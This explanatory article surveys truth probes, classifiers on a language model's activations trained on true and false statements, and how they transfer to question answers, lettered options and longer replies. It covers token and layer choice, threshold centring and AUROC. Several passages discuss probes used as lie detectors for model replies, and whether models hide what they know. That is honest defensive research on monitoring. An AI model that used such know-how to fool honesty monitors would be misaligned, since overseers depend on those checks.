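# Using truth probes trained on statements to judge question answers and free-form text

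## What a statement-trained truth probe is and what question answering changes

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a text is true from a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing the text. The probe receives only these numbers, not the words. Researchers build such probes because language models produce false sentences as fluently as true ones. Asking the model whether it was right is a weak check, since the same process that produced the error also produces the reply.

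Most truth probes learn from short declarative sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", each labelled true or false. Users of language models mostly want to judge answers to questions instead. Marks and Tegmark (2023) deliberately excluded this case in *The Geometry of Truth*, whose datasets several later studies reuse. They do not count "What country is Paris in? France" as a text with a truth value. A statement-trained probe will still return a score for it, as it would for any vector of the right length, and only measurement can show whether that score reflects the answer's truth.

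### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token gets a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the". At any layer, the new vector for "plays" can depend on the previous layer's vectors for "Mike", "Trout" and "plays", but not on those for "for" or "the", which come later. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to assign a probability to each possible next token, such as "Angels".

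An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations, and a typical probe uses one of them.

The probe usually reads the last token's vector, because each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "The earth is round", only the vector at the end can hold information about the whole sentence, since the vector at "The" is the same whatever follows.

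Marks and Tegmark checked that the last token does sum up the statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled example statements and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also saved the activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. They copied these into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time, and recorded how far each copy pushed the model from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copies made a difference in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to output its verdict. A full stop carries no information about cities by itself, so whatever matters there must have come from the sentence. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, though, the full stop played this role for city statements but not for Spanish translations.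 The last token often sums up the text in these models, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

A probe can be applied to the activations at the full stop or at the word before it. Levinstein and Herrmann found in initial tests that the choice made little difference to their probes. Marks and Tegmark preferred the full stop because activations at the last word sometimes grouped by the word itself. For example, all the sentences ending in "China" formed one cluster, whether true or false. Short answers to questions often have no full stop.

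### Three probes

Write h for the chosen activation. **Logistic regression**, in the version Poulis and colleagues use, computes

p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here μ is the average activation over the training statements, w is a vector of weights, one per number in h, and the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w until the formula gives high probabilities to the true statements and low probabilities to the false ones. Since the score depends only on how far h lies along w, w is the probe's truth direction.

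The **mass-mean probe** of Marks and Tegmark needs no such fitting. It takes the mean activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and that of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(true | h) = σ(θ · h), with the data centred on their mean.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with true statements averaging (2, 1) and false ones (0, 1). Then θ = (2, 0), and if there are equally many of each, the overall mean is (1, 1). Centring a new statement's activation of (1.8, 5) gives (0.8, 4), so its score is 1.6, and σ(1.6) is about 0.83. The second number has no effect on the score because its average is the same for true and false statements.

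Marks and Tegmark preferred this crude method because of how logistic regression handles features other than truth. Statements vary in these features too, and the directions that encode them may not be orthogonal to the one that encodes truth. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference, which helps it classify the training data but can move w away from the direction the model itself uses for truth. The mass-mean probe leaves θ unchanged and makes the correction with a separate factor, Σ⁻¹, giving σ(θ · Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. Marks and Tegmark apply that factor only when the test data resemble the training data, so they use the probe without it on a new format.

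**SAPLMA** (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) is a small neural network from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. It passes h through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units:

a₁ = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), a₂ = ReLU(W₂a₁ + b₂), a₃ = ReLU(W₃a₂ + b₃), p(true | h) = σ(w · a₃ + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For an activation of 4,096 numbers that makes about 1.1 million adjustable weights, against 4,096 for the logistic regression above. The network can draw curved boundaries between true and false, and for the same reason it has no single truth direction. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on a sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% with the model OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2-7b. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States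 Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and came within a fraction of a percentage point of both figures. They also had to inspect the code to learn that the probe reads the last token, which the original paper does not mention.

The extra capacity seems to help little on stronger models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared logistic regression, the mass-mean probe, a SAPLMA-style network and a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes by the widest possible margin. They trained each probe on affirmative statements and tested it on negated ones. The differences between the four were negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards.

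### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

Take four statements. A probe gives the two true ones scores of 0.95 and 0.90, and the two false ones 0.80 and 0.70.

Accuracy is the share of classifications that are correct at a given threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies all four statements as true and its accuracy is 50%, while at 0.85 its accuracy is 100%.

AUROC is the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Here the true item scores higher in all four pairs, which gives an AUROC of 1.0. If the second true statement had scored 0.75, it would have ranked below the false one at 0.80, and AUROC would be 3/4. A probe that finds nothing gets about 0.5, the same as guessing, while a value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes well but scores false items above true ones.

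Calibration concerns the scores as probabilities. If a probe gives ten answers a score of 0.7 each, about seven should be right. Bao and colleagues measure this with the expected calibration error: sort the predictions into N equally filled bins, compare the mean predicted probability xᵢ in each bin with the share yᵢ that is in fact true, and average the gaps,

ECE = (1/N) Σ |yᵢ − xᵢ|.

If one bin predicts 0.9 but 60% of its statements are true, and another predicts 0.2 and 20% are true, the error is (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15. They also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. The four statements above give a Brier score of 0.29, so a probe that ranks statements perfectly can still score worse than one that always outputs 0.5.

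Changes of format are likely to affect AUROC and accuracy differently. If every score shifts upwards on a new kind of text, AUROC stays the same while accuracy at the old threshold falls sharply. Azaria and Mitchell saw a milder form of this when they tested SAPLMA on sentences a model had generated.

### The statements

Azaria and Mitchell's collection has 6,084 sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For every topic except scientific facts, they turned a row from a table of facts into a true sentence ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made a false one by using the value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34").

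Marks and Tegmark built narrower sets with more care. Their city statements follow the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" and cover cities of more than 500,000 people. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each was the right answer, so that a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Their translation set has sentences such as "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'." Both sets have negated versions, made by inserting "not". Bao and colleagues use six topics, adding animal classes ("The salmon is a fish.") and element symbols ("Thallium has the symbol Tl."), among others, again with negations.

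The negated sets help distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects predictable text. True sentences tend to be more predictable. For the city statements, truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text correlate at 0.85. For the negated statements, the correlation is −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that had only learned to detect predictable text would therefore do well on the plain statements and fail on the negated ones.

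Early probes failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained SAPLMA-type probes on affirmative statements from LLaMA 30b, and the probes were right only 37% to 41% of the time on negated scientific facts, which is worse than chance. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explain that true and false statements separate along one direction when affirmative and another when negated, so a probe has to be trained on both types. Results also depend on the model and layer. Bao and colleagues found no transfer from affirmative to negated statements on any of six topics in Llama-2-7B, but found transfer on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that probes for statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements when taken from early layers, while those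 from middle layers classified them correctly.

In larger models, probes often transfer well from one topic to another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and in LLaMA-2-13B and 70B these probes correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish translations.

All of this relies on rather artificial text. Servedio and colleagues object that a probe learns little about ordinary language from fixed templates, and that random substitution produces falsehoods no model is likely to generate, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Wrong answers to real questions, by contrast, tend to be plausible.

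### One fact in five formats

The capital of Australia is Canberra, but many people think it is Sydney. The table shows this fact in the five formats that matter for question answering.

| Format | Text the model processes | Token the probe reads | What that token has to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." | The full stop | One complete claim |
| Question with short answer | "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer: Canberra" | The last piece of "Canberra" | A claim that the text leaves in two halves |
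| Lettered option | "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Options: A. Sydney B. Canberra C. Perth D. Hobart Answer: B" | "B" | Which city the letter stands for, and whether that city fits the question |
| Answer to a misleading question | "Question: Why did Australia make Sydney its capital? Answer: It did not; the capital is Canberra." | The full stop | A rejected premise and the claim that replaces it |
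| Sentence inside a longer reply | "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city between Sydney and Melbourne. Parliament moved there in 1927." | "Canberra", or the final full stop | At "Canberra", the claim so far; at the end, several claims at once |

The short-answer and lettered layouts follow the templates of Bao and colleagues. In both, the text ends without a full stop, so a probe trained on activations at punctuation marks has to be applied to those at a word or a letter. The letter is the more unusual case because "B" has no meaning until the model links it to the option list, and the same token can be right for one question and wrong for another.

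With the misleading question, the correct answer contains a "not" and the text contains the false belief. Both are known to risk misleading a probe that was trained on affirmative statements or that relies on how expected a text is. A wrong answer can also look harmless on its own. For example, "Because it was the largest city" is wrong only because the question's premise is false.

For longer replies, the choice of which token to probe becomes important. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer freely and trained probes at several token positions. They define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". With Mistral-7b-instruct on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, probes reached an AUROC of 0.71 at the last generated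 token and 0.85 at the exact answer. On mathematics questions, the figures were 0.74 and 0.92. Each probe was trained and tested on the same kind of reply, so the gap comes from where the information is located, not from a change of format.

Some changes of format do little harm to a probe's performance. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied a probe trained on plain statements to new statements wrapped in a chat template, the fixed markup that identifies the speaker. AUROC was 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. This is a very mild test, because the claim inside the template was still a whole sentence.

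### A true text and a correct answer

A probe for question answering can target either whether a text the model reads is true or whether an answer the model produces is correct. Poulis and colleagues treat work on the two as separate lines of research, and the two labels can differ for the same question. If a model reads the question about Australia's capital with the supplied answer "Sydney", the text is false, but the same model may well write the correct answer, "Canberra", when it generates its own.

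To build a dataset for testing the truth of texts, the researcher chooses both the right and the wrong answers, and the same dataset works for every model. To build one for testing the correctness of a model's answers, Orgad and colleagues put each question to the model, compare its reply with a reference answer, label it 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect, and leave out refusals. This dataset is specific to that model, since another would make different mistakes.

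A model's activations depend only on the sequence of tokens, so "Canberra" after a given question produces the same vectors whether the model generated it or a researcher pasted it in. But wrong answers supplied by a researcher can be absurd, whereas the model's own wrong answers are ones to which it assigned high probability. A probe that partly measures plausibility will therefore look better on supplied answers than on model-written ones.

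Some probes can only have the second target. Orgad and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA with a probe at the last token of the question, before the model has given an answer that could be true or false. Such a probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, so it cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one when the model gives both in two samples for the same question.

The answer a probe rates as correct may also differ from the one the model gives the highest probability. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes querying a model from probing it. Querying ranks possible answers a by p(a | q), the probability the model gives them after question q. Probing feeds in the question and answer together and computes p(correct | h) from the model's hidden state h. In the paper's example, the model gives "yes" a high probability when asked whether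 Sting is a police officer, while the probe rates "no" as more likely to be correct. The probes, trained on question-answer pairs, were somewhat more accurate than queries and much better calibrated. Cases where both were confident and only the probe was right were rare on two of the three datasets, so most of the disagreement gives little support to the claim that models hide what they know.

Either kind of probe might also accidentally pick up the model's own assessment of an answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly answers 197 to 14 × 14, then endorses the answer by giving a probability of 0.86 to "Yes" when asked whether it is correct. Correctness and endorsement usually go together, so ordinary tests cannot show which of them a probe follows. Lu collected exceptions from four models of up to 14 billion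 parameters and applied a mass-mean probe trained on correctness labels, transferring it from mathematics to questions about film actors and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Lu selected cases in which the model was confident of its judgement, so the results do not show how common such conflicts are in normal use, but they do show that good transfer alone does not prove that a probe tracks the truth.

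## Preparing a question and answer for the probe

Before a statement-trained probe can score an answer, someone has to decide how to word the question and answer, which token and layer to take the activation from, and what score the answer must exceed to count as true.

### Wording

Rewriting the question and answer as a plain statement brings the wording closest to the probe's training data. For example, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Canberra" become "The capital of Australia is Canberra." *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) used a Deepseek model to turn a set of questions into claims this way. Whoever writes the statement, usually another language model, can introduce errors, and some answers are hard to convert. "Because it was the largest city", for instance, becomes a full claim only if it includes the question's false premise. If the probed model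 wrote the original answer, rewriting also means that the probe reads activations from a new text instead of those the model computed while answering.

Joining the question and answer as "Question: ... Answer: ..." needs no rewriter and leaves the answer unchanged. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used this format with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, and read the last token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used the shorter "Q: ... A: ..." on the same benchmark with three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Probes trained on some of the questions and tested on others had an AUROC between 0.957 and 0.969. A linear probe can therefore detect truth very well in this format when trained on it, but this result doesn't show whether a probe trained on statements would find the same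 direction.

The prompt can also ask the model to judge the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." with the prompt "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:". They trained a separate probe for each prompt, each layer and each of nine tasks, which ranged from city facts to counting and arithmetic. They measured the cosine similarity of the resulting truth directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

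In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two prompts gave almost orthogonal directions for simple city facts, their negations and conjunctions of two facts. For arithmetic and counting, the directions were more alike in the last layers. When Poulis and colleagues applied the bare-statement probes to the prompts with the instruction, the probes for city facts and negations lost a lot of AUROC at some layers and little at others. The counting probes did much worse throughout, while the arithmetic probes lost some performance but did not collapse.

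It may seem odd that nearly orthogonal probes can transfer at all. Let u be the difference between the average activations of true and false texts in the new format, and let the probe's direction w have length 1. The gap between the two classes in the probe's scores is then

w · u = ‖u‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and u. If ‖u‖ is 10 and cos θ is only 0.2, the gap is 2. With normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class, AUROC is still above 0.99, while with a standard deviation of 3 it is about 0.68. A small cosine thus makes a probe fragile without necessarily making it useless. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives the same relation for a network that processes coloured shapes. A probe that separates squares from circles among red shapes works on blue ones to the extent that the two directions align, and if the cosine is negative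 it gets them the wrong way round. The cosine between two trained probes is only a rough guide to θ, since logistic regression also tilts each probe away from unrelated features.

Most of the change in direction seems to depend on how the prompt ends. When Poulis and colleagues kept "Is the following correct?" but dropped "Answer:", so that the text ended with the statement, the directions were again close to those for bare statements. They also tried two control prompts that kept "Answer:" but put a meaningless sentence ("Green table running bright.") or a neutral instruction ("Read the following sentence.") before the statement. Both changed the direction in most layers, but less than asking the model to judge correctness did.

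Asking for a judgement can help if the training texts also contain the request. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three kinds of city facts without an instruction and 1.0 with one. The improvement was larger for two-step sums, where transfer was weak without an instruction and reached 0.96 with one. The control prompts didn't produce this improvement, so extra words alone don't explain it. Probes still transferred poorly to counting tasks with longer lists under every prompt.

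These gains did not hold across all models and tasks. Poulis and colleagues also tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2b-it and Gemma-2-9b-it. In the Gemma models, the instruction mainly improved transfer to city facts from counting tasks, not from arithmetic. For some tasks, it also made truth readable only at a later layer or lowered the best AUROC. Every text in these experiments contained a complete statement, so the results don't directly show how such an instruction affects a question with a short answer. At the colon after "Answer:", the model is also about to output its verdict, so the probe may read the model's own assessment rather than truth, a confusion Lu found in probes trained on correctness.

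The exact words of the request seem to matter less. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained with different instructions were highly aligned with each other. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) added a follow-up question after the model's reply and trained a probe on the yes-or-no token of the answer. Median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on the two classes) was 0.82 when they asked "Did you lie" and 0.79 when they asked about honesty or truthfulness. Several wordings therefore work, but they trained a new probe for each one, so the result doesn't show that a single probe works for all of them.

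Adding a request only at test time is a poor choice for a probe trained on bare statements. The request should go into both the training and test texts, or into neither.

### Text before the claim

Even without a request, a joined question and answer differs from a statement because text precedes the answer. Adarsh and colleagues measured how preceding text affects a statement's truth vector. They used four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and eight datasets that paired each claim with a passage, such as a fact-check, a film synopsis or a company description. The passages averaged 51 to 658 words, depending on the dataset, which is longer than a typical question.

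For each claim they built four prompts, telling the model to support or refute it, with or without the passage. They took the activation at the end of each prompt, just before the model's reply. The truth vector is the activation that leads to the true reply minus the one that leads to the false reply:

v = a(true) − a(false).

They then compared v with and without the passage, in both angle and length.

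In early layers the two vectors were roughly orthogonal. The angle between them fell sharply in the middle layers, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in the Llama and Mistral models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller ones. It never reached zero, and in later layers it stayed level or grew again, depending on the model and dataset. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training caused larger rotations than passages that agreed with it.

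Length changed less consistently. In the final layer, the average ratio of the truth vector's length with the passage to its length without it ranged from 0.85 to 1.34, and it was above 1 in about two thirds of the combinations of model and dataset. The effects of rotation and rescaling multiply in the formula for the gap. If a passage makes the truth vector 1.2 times as long but turns it by 60 degrees, the gap along the old direction shrinks to 1.2 × cos 60° = 0.6 of its former size.

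The relevance of the text also affects how far the truth vector turns, but not consistently. For political claims in Llama, the matching passage turned the vector 12 to 14 degrees further than any of five kinds of unrelated text. For one set of legal claims, the order reversed, and strings of random characters turned it about 10 degrees further than the matching passage.

Two differences in set-up could explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding of Poulis and colleagues that putting "Is the following correct?" in front of a statement barely changes the direction. Adarsh and colleagues used long, informative passages and read a token at which the model was about to support or refute the claim. Poulis and colleagues added only four words and read the full stop at the end of the statement. A question falls between these cases because it is short, but the answer makes no claim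 without it. Some rotation is likely, and its size has to be measured for the model and layer in use.

### The token

A full stop avoids the clustering by last word described earlier, because it is the same token after a right answer and after a wrong one. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tested pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", with and without the full stop. At layer 0, before the model has processed anything, the final full stops are identical, so AUROC must be 0.5. Without the full stops, AUROC averaged 0.534 over six models, because the probe was reading the last word. The effect is small but unrelated to the model's knowledge. Ending the answer with a full stop, as in "Answer: Canberra.", removes the effect and also gives a probe trained on full stops the same token to read.

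Whether the text ends in a colon or a full stop matters little in itself, and the text before the punctuation mark has far more influence. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon after "Answer" with a full stop, the directions for the two versions were closely aligned, especially in the later layers where truth becomes readable.

An option letter is riskier because the activation at "B" contains information about the letter as well as the answer, so a probe could score "B" higher than "C" whatever the question. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends separating the output symbol from the meaning of the answer and reporting checks that this worked. With lettered options, the simplest way to separate them is to make each letter correct equally often. Another is to write out the chosen option ("B. Canberra.") and read the activation at the full stop.

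In longer answers, probing the words that contain the actual answer often works better than probing the end, as Orgad and colleagues showed for probes trained on such answers. To find those words, they gave the question and the reply to a language model, which extracted the short answer or reported that there was none. They then searched for the extracted answer in the reply and probed its first and last tokens, along with the tokens just before and after it. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) used GPT-4o to extract the answer, with up to five attempts per example, and reports an accuracy of 96.6% for the answer tokens. It left out examples on which every attempt failed, so its results cover only replies from which GPT-4o could extract an answer.

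*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues against reading the score at any fixed token position. Nobody knows in advance where the signal is strongest, the paper argues, so the method should search for it. It also shows that existing probes give confident scores at words such as "the" and "of" early in a sentence, before there is any claim to judge, so a score from the wrong token can look as convincing as one from the right token.

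Scoring every token of an answer can make a probe perform worse. On TruthfulQA, Sadeghi and Becker applied a direction learned at the last token to every token of the answer and kept the highest score. This lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 compared with reading only the last token. Averaging the activations over the answer and computing a new direction from the averages lowered AUROC by less than 0.02.

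In chat models, a probe can also read the end-of-turn token, which closes each reply. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe trained on plain statements about cities and Spanish translations. The test used one-sentence replies from Llama 3.3 70B, with a true and a false reply to each question under the same system prompt. AUROC was 0.61 when the probe read the last token of the sentence and 0.90 when it read the end-of-turn token. Also placing the training statements inside a chat template gave 0.89, so nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of token. The end-of-turn token is identical in every reply and, like a full stop, has little meaning of its own. The result is less informative about long replies, where the token follows many claims.

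Chat templates differ in how many special tokens they put at the end of a reply, so the third token from the end may be a word for one model and a special token for another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore recommends defining positions relative to the template.

### The layer

Bao and colleagues chose the layer by comparing how far apart the true and false statements are with how much they vary among themselves. In the notation of Poulis and colleagues, the ratio at each layer is

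R = (‖μ_true − μ‖² + ‖μ_false − μ‖²) / (Var_true + Var_false),

where μ_true and μ_false are the average activations of the two classes and μ is the overall average. The layer with the highest R wins. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, counting from 0. In the weaker Llama-2-7B, only Spanish translations produced a clear peak. When Poulis and colleagues computed R for their nine tasks, the peak came at different layers for different tasks, so no single layer was best for all of them.

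A common alternative is to pick the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out training data. This can fail badly if the probe will be used on another format. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the city probes of Poulis and colleagues that ranked negated statements the wrong way round came from layers 4 to 10, yet they were almost perfect on affirmative statements.

Poulis and colleagues traced this to two directions that Bürger and colleagues had described. True and false statements swap sides along the first direction when the sentence contains "not", but stay on the same sides along the second. At layer 7, the first direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the second only about 10%, so a probe trained on affirmative statements mostly followed the first. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the second explained more than the first. The directions learned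 at different layers also became more alike from the middle of the model onwards.

An early-layer probe could therefore rate a correct reply such as "It did not" as false just because it contains "not". Layer 12, selected using R in the base version of the same model, is also a doubtful choice because the two directions are equally strong there.

von Klinski and colleagues ran into the same problem with layer selection. Their rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC, which for two of the probes they tested meant layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B. One of these probes had an AUROC of 0.65 at layer 4 on replies the model had written, against 0.86 at layer 22. For both probes they dropped the rule and chose the layer using separate role-play data.

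The choice of layer matters less from the middle of the model onwards, at least for probes trained on the right format. Sadeghi and Becker's probes for TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.886 at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. For factual questions in a similar model, the evidence supports starting at about layer 15, where preceding text also has the smallest effect. Arithmetic needs later layers, because the model has to compute the result before it can represent whether the stated one is right. If there are no labelled answers in the new format, testing the probe on negated statements is a better way to choose a layer than testing it on more statements of the kind it was trained on.

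### The threshold

Suppose a probe gives every true statement a score of +2 and every false one −2, and classifies a text as true if its score is above 0. On question-answer pairs, it gives correct answers +5 and wrong answers +1. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 1.0. But both scores are above 0, so the probe classifies every answer as true. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, its accuracy is 50%, compared with 100% on the statements.

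The cause lies in the formula for the score, w · (h − μ), where μ is the average activation of the training statements. Question-answer pairs have a different average, μ_QA, because their layout, length and last token are different. This adds the same amount, w · (μ_QA − μ), to every score, whether the answer is right or wrong. Centring on the new format's mean takes it away again:

w · (h − μ_QA) = w · (h − μ) − w · (μ_QA − μ).

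In the example, the question-answer pairs have an average score of (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 and the statements have an average score of 0, so the amount to subtract is 3.

| Text | Original score | Probability | Centred score | Probability after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +5 | 0.99 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Wrong answer | +1 | 0.73 | −2 | 0.12 |

Accuracy at a threshold of 0 is back at 100%, and the probabilities make sense again.

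The repair needs a batch of examples from the new format, because a single answer's activation would be its own mean, giving it a centred score of 0 whether it was right or wrong. The batch doesn't need labels, but the share of correct answers in it matters. If correct answers score 5, wrong ones score 1, and 90% are correct, the average score is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. That still separates the two classes, but if the scores of correct answers are spread between 4 and 6, those below 4.6 count as wrong. A few labelled answers avoid this, because they allow the cutoff to be the midpoint between the two classes' average scores, which is 3 whatever the mix.

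In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) centred their activations separately for each format and topic because they wanted to study the direction alone and expected the offset to depend on the prompt. They point out that such a probe can't be used directly on a single new conversation, because its user has to infer the right centring or train an offset for that format. The accuracies they report therefore depend on the threshold problem already being solved.

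Cooney and colleagues instead set the threshold so that their probe flagged 1% of a set of ordinary replies to instructions. This method also needs no truth labels, but it controls how often the probe flags a reply without controlling how often the probe is right. The threshold is also only as good as the match between those replies and the ones the probe will be used on.

Centring can restore accuracy when AUROC is high, but it does not help when the probe's direction no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

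## Results on question-answer pairs and multiple-choice options

Bao and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a truth direction learned from statements still works on questions. They trained probes only on short statements and applied them to exam questions, trivia, questions about a supplied passage and summaries of news articles. The probes generally did better than guessing, but it is harder to say by how much. In the one case with exact numbers, the probe accepted almost two thirds of the wrong answers.

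### Five datasets, one set of probes

The training statements covered six topics and included negations. The main model was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and all probes read layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. Bao and colleagues compared four kinds of probe. Only the linear support vector machine outputs a score s instead of a probability, so they converted its score to a probability with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers A and B so that σ(As + B) matches the labels of held-out training statements.

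A control experiment checked that a probe cannot create a truth direction by itself. The model's weights were replaced with random numbers, and the probes were trained on 70% of the animal statements and tested on the rest. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the original model.

Before testing the probes on questions, they tested them on facts joined with "and" or "or". All four probes ranked these compound statements better than chance, though results with "or" were weaker for animals, element symbols and Spanish translations. The training statements covered the facts in these tests, so only the logical form was new, whereas the questions changed both the facts and the format.

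| Dataset | Text the model processes | Where the wrong answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam question, four lettered options and a letter | One wrong option per question |
| TriviaQA | Trivia question and a short answer | The model's own mistakes |
| SciQ | Passage, science question, lettered options and a letter | One random wrong option per question |
| BoolQ | Passage, yes-or-no question and an answer | The correct answer, flipped |
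| XSum | News article and a summary | A separate collection of summaries with errors |

MMLU is a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Bao and colleagues made 5,700 texts from it by taking 50 questions per subject and pairing each with its correct option and one wrong option. One question is about the GDP per capita of the United States in 1850, with the options "About $300", "About $3k", "About $8k" and "About $15k". One of its two texts ends in "Answer: B", and the probe reads the activation at "B". The right and wrong versions of a question differ only in that last letter.

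TriviaQA is the only one of the five datasets that uses answers written by the probed model rather than supplied ones. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question at a temperature of 1, so the model picked each token with the probability it assigned to that token.

In SciQ, BoolQ and XSum, the model can find the answer in the preceding text. "True" means that the answer or summary agrees with that text, which could be false. Bao and colleagues included these datasets to test whether a probe trained on facts from the model's memory also responds to agreement with a source. XSum provides the least convincing evidence of the three because its true and false summaries come from different collections, so a probe might partly tell them apart by style. The final XSum set had 998 summaries, half of them true.

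### The effect of solved examples

Language models often do better on a task when the prompt starts with a few solved examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. Bao and colleagues tested MMLU with no examples, with five correct ones, and with two correct ones followed by three wrong ones. For TriviaQA they used 5 or 20 correct examples, partly to keep the model's answers short.

Adding examples to the prompt generally improved the probe's ranking of right answers over wrong ones. On MMLU, the prompt with three wrong examples worked almost as well as the one with five correct examples. Bao and colleagues conclude that the probe scores the final question and answer and treats everything before them as context. This is reassuring for practical use, since a probe that responded to any falsehood in the prompt would have lowered the scores of right answers too.

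The result also has a more modest explanation. The same kind of examples precede the right and wrong answers to a question, so if false examples lower both scores by the same amount, AUROC does not change. Such a shift would affect calibration, which few-shot prompting did not reliably improve. Among the MMLU and TriviaQA results, only the support vector machine on TriviaQA became better calibrated with examples.

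Examples and answer options also tended to help on the three datasets that supply a text. Again, ranking sometimes improved while the probabilities got worse. This happened with logistic regression on SciQ and BoolQ, the neural network on BoolQ, and the mass-mean probe on XSum. Bao and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause.

Of the four probes, the support vector machine had the best classification and calibration on MMLU and TriviaQA. Platt scaling probably accounts for part of its advantage in calibration, so the comparison with the other probes is somewhat unequal. Platt scaling would work for any probe that outputs a score.

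A second model, Mistral-7B, behaved similarly on MMLU and TriviaQA, but not on all the datasets that supply a text. Adding the options "Yes" and "No" to BoolQ questions worsened both ranking and calibration, as did adding a first example to the summarisation prompt. Bao and colleagues attribute this to Mistral-7B being a weaker model. A prompt that improves results with one model may therefore worsen them with another.

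### How strong the transfer is

Bao and colleagues chart the AUROC and calibration results for questions without giving exact values. They describe the transfer as good, but their standard is low. They count any AUROC above 0.5 as success for negated and compound statements, and the only reference line in the charts for questions marks random guessing.

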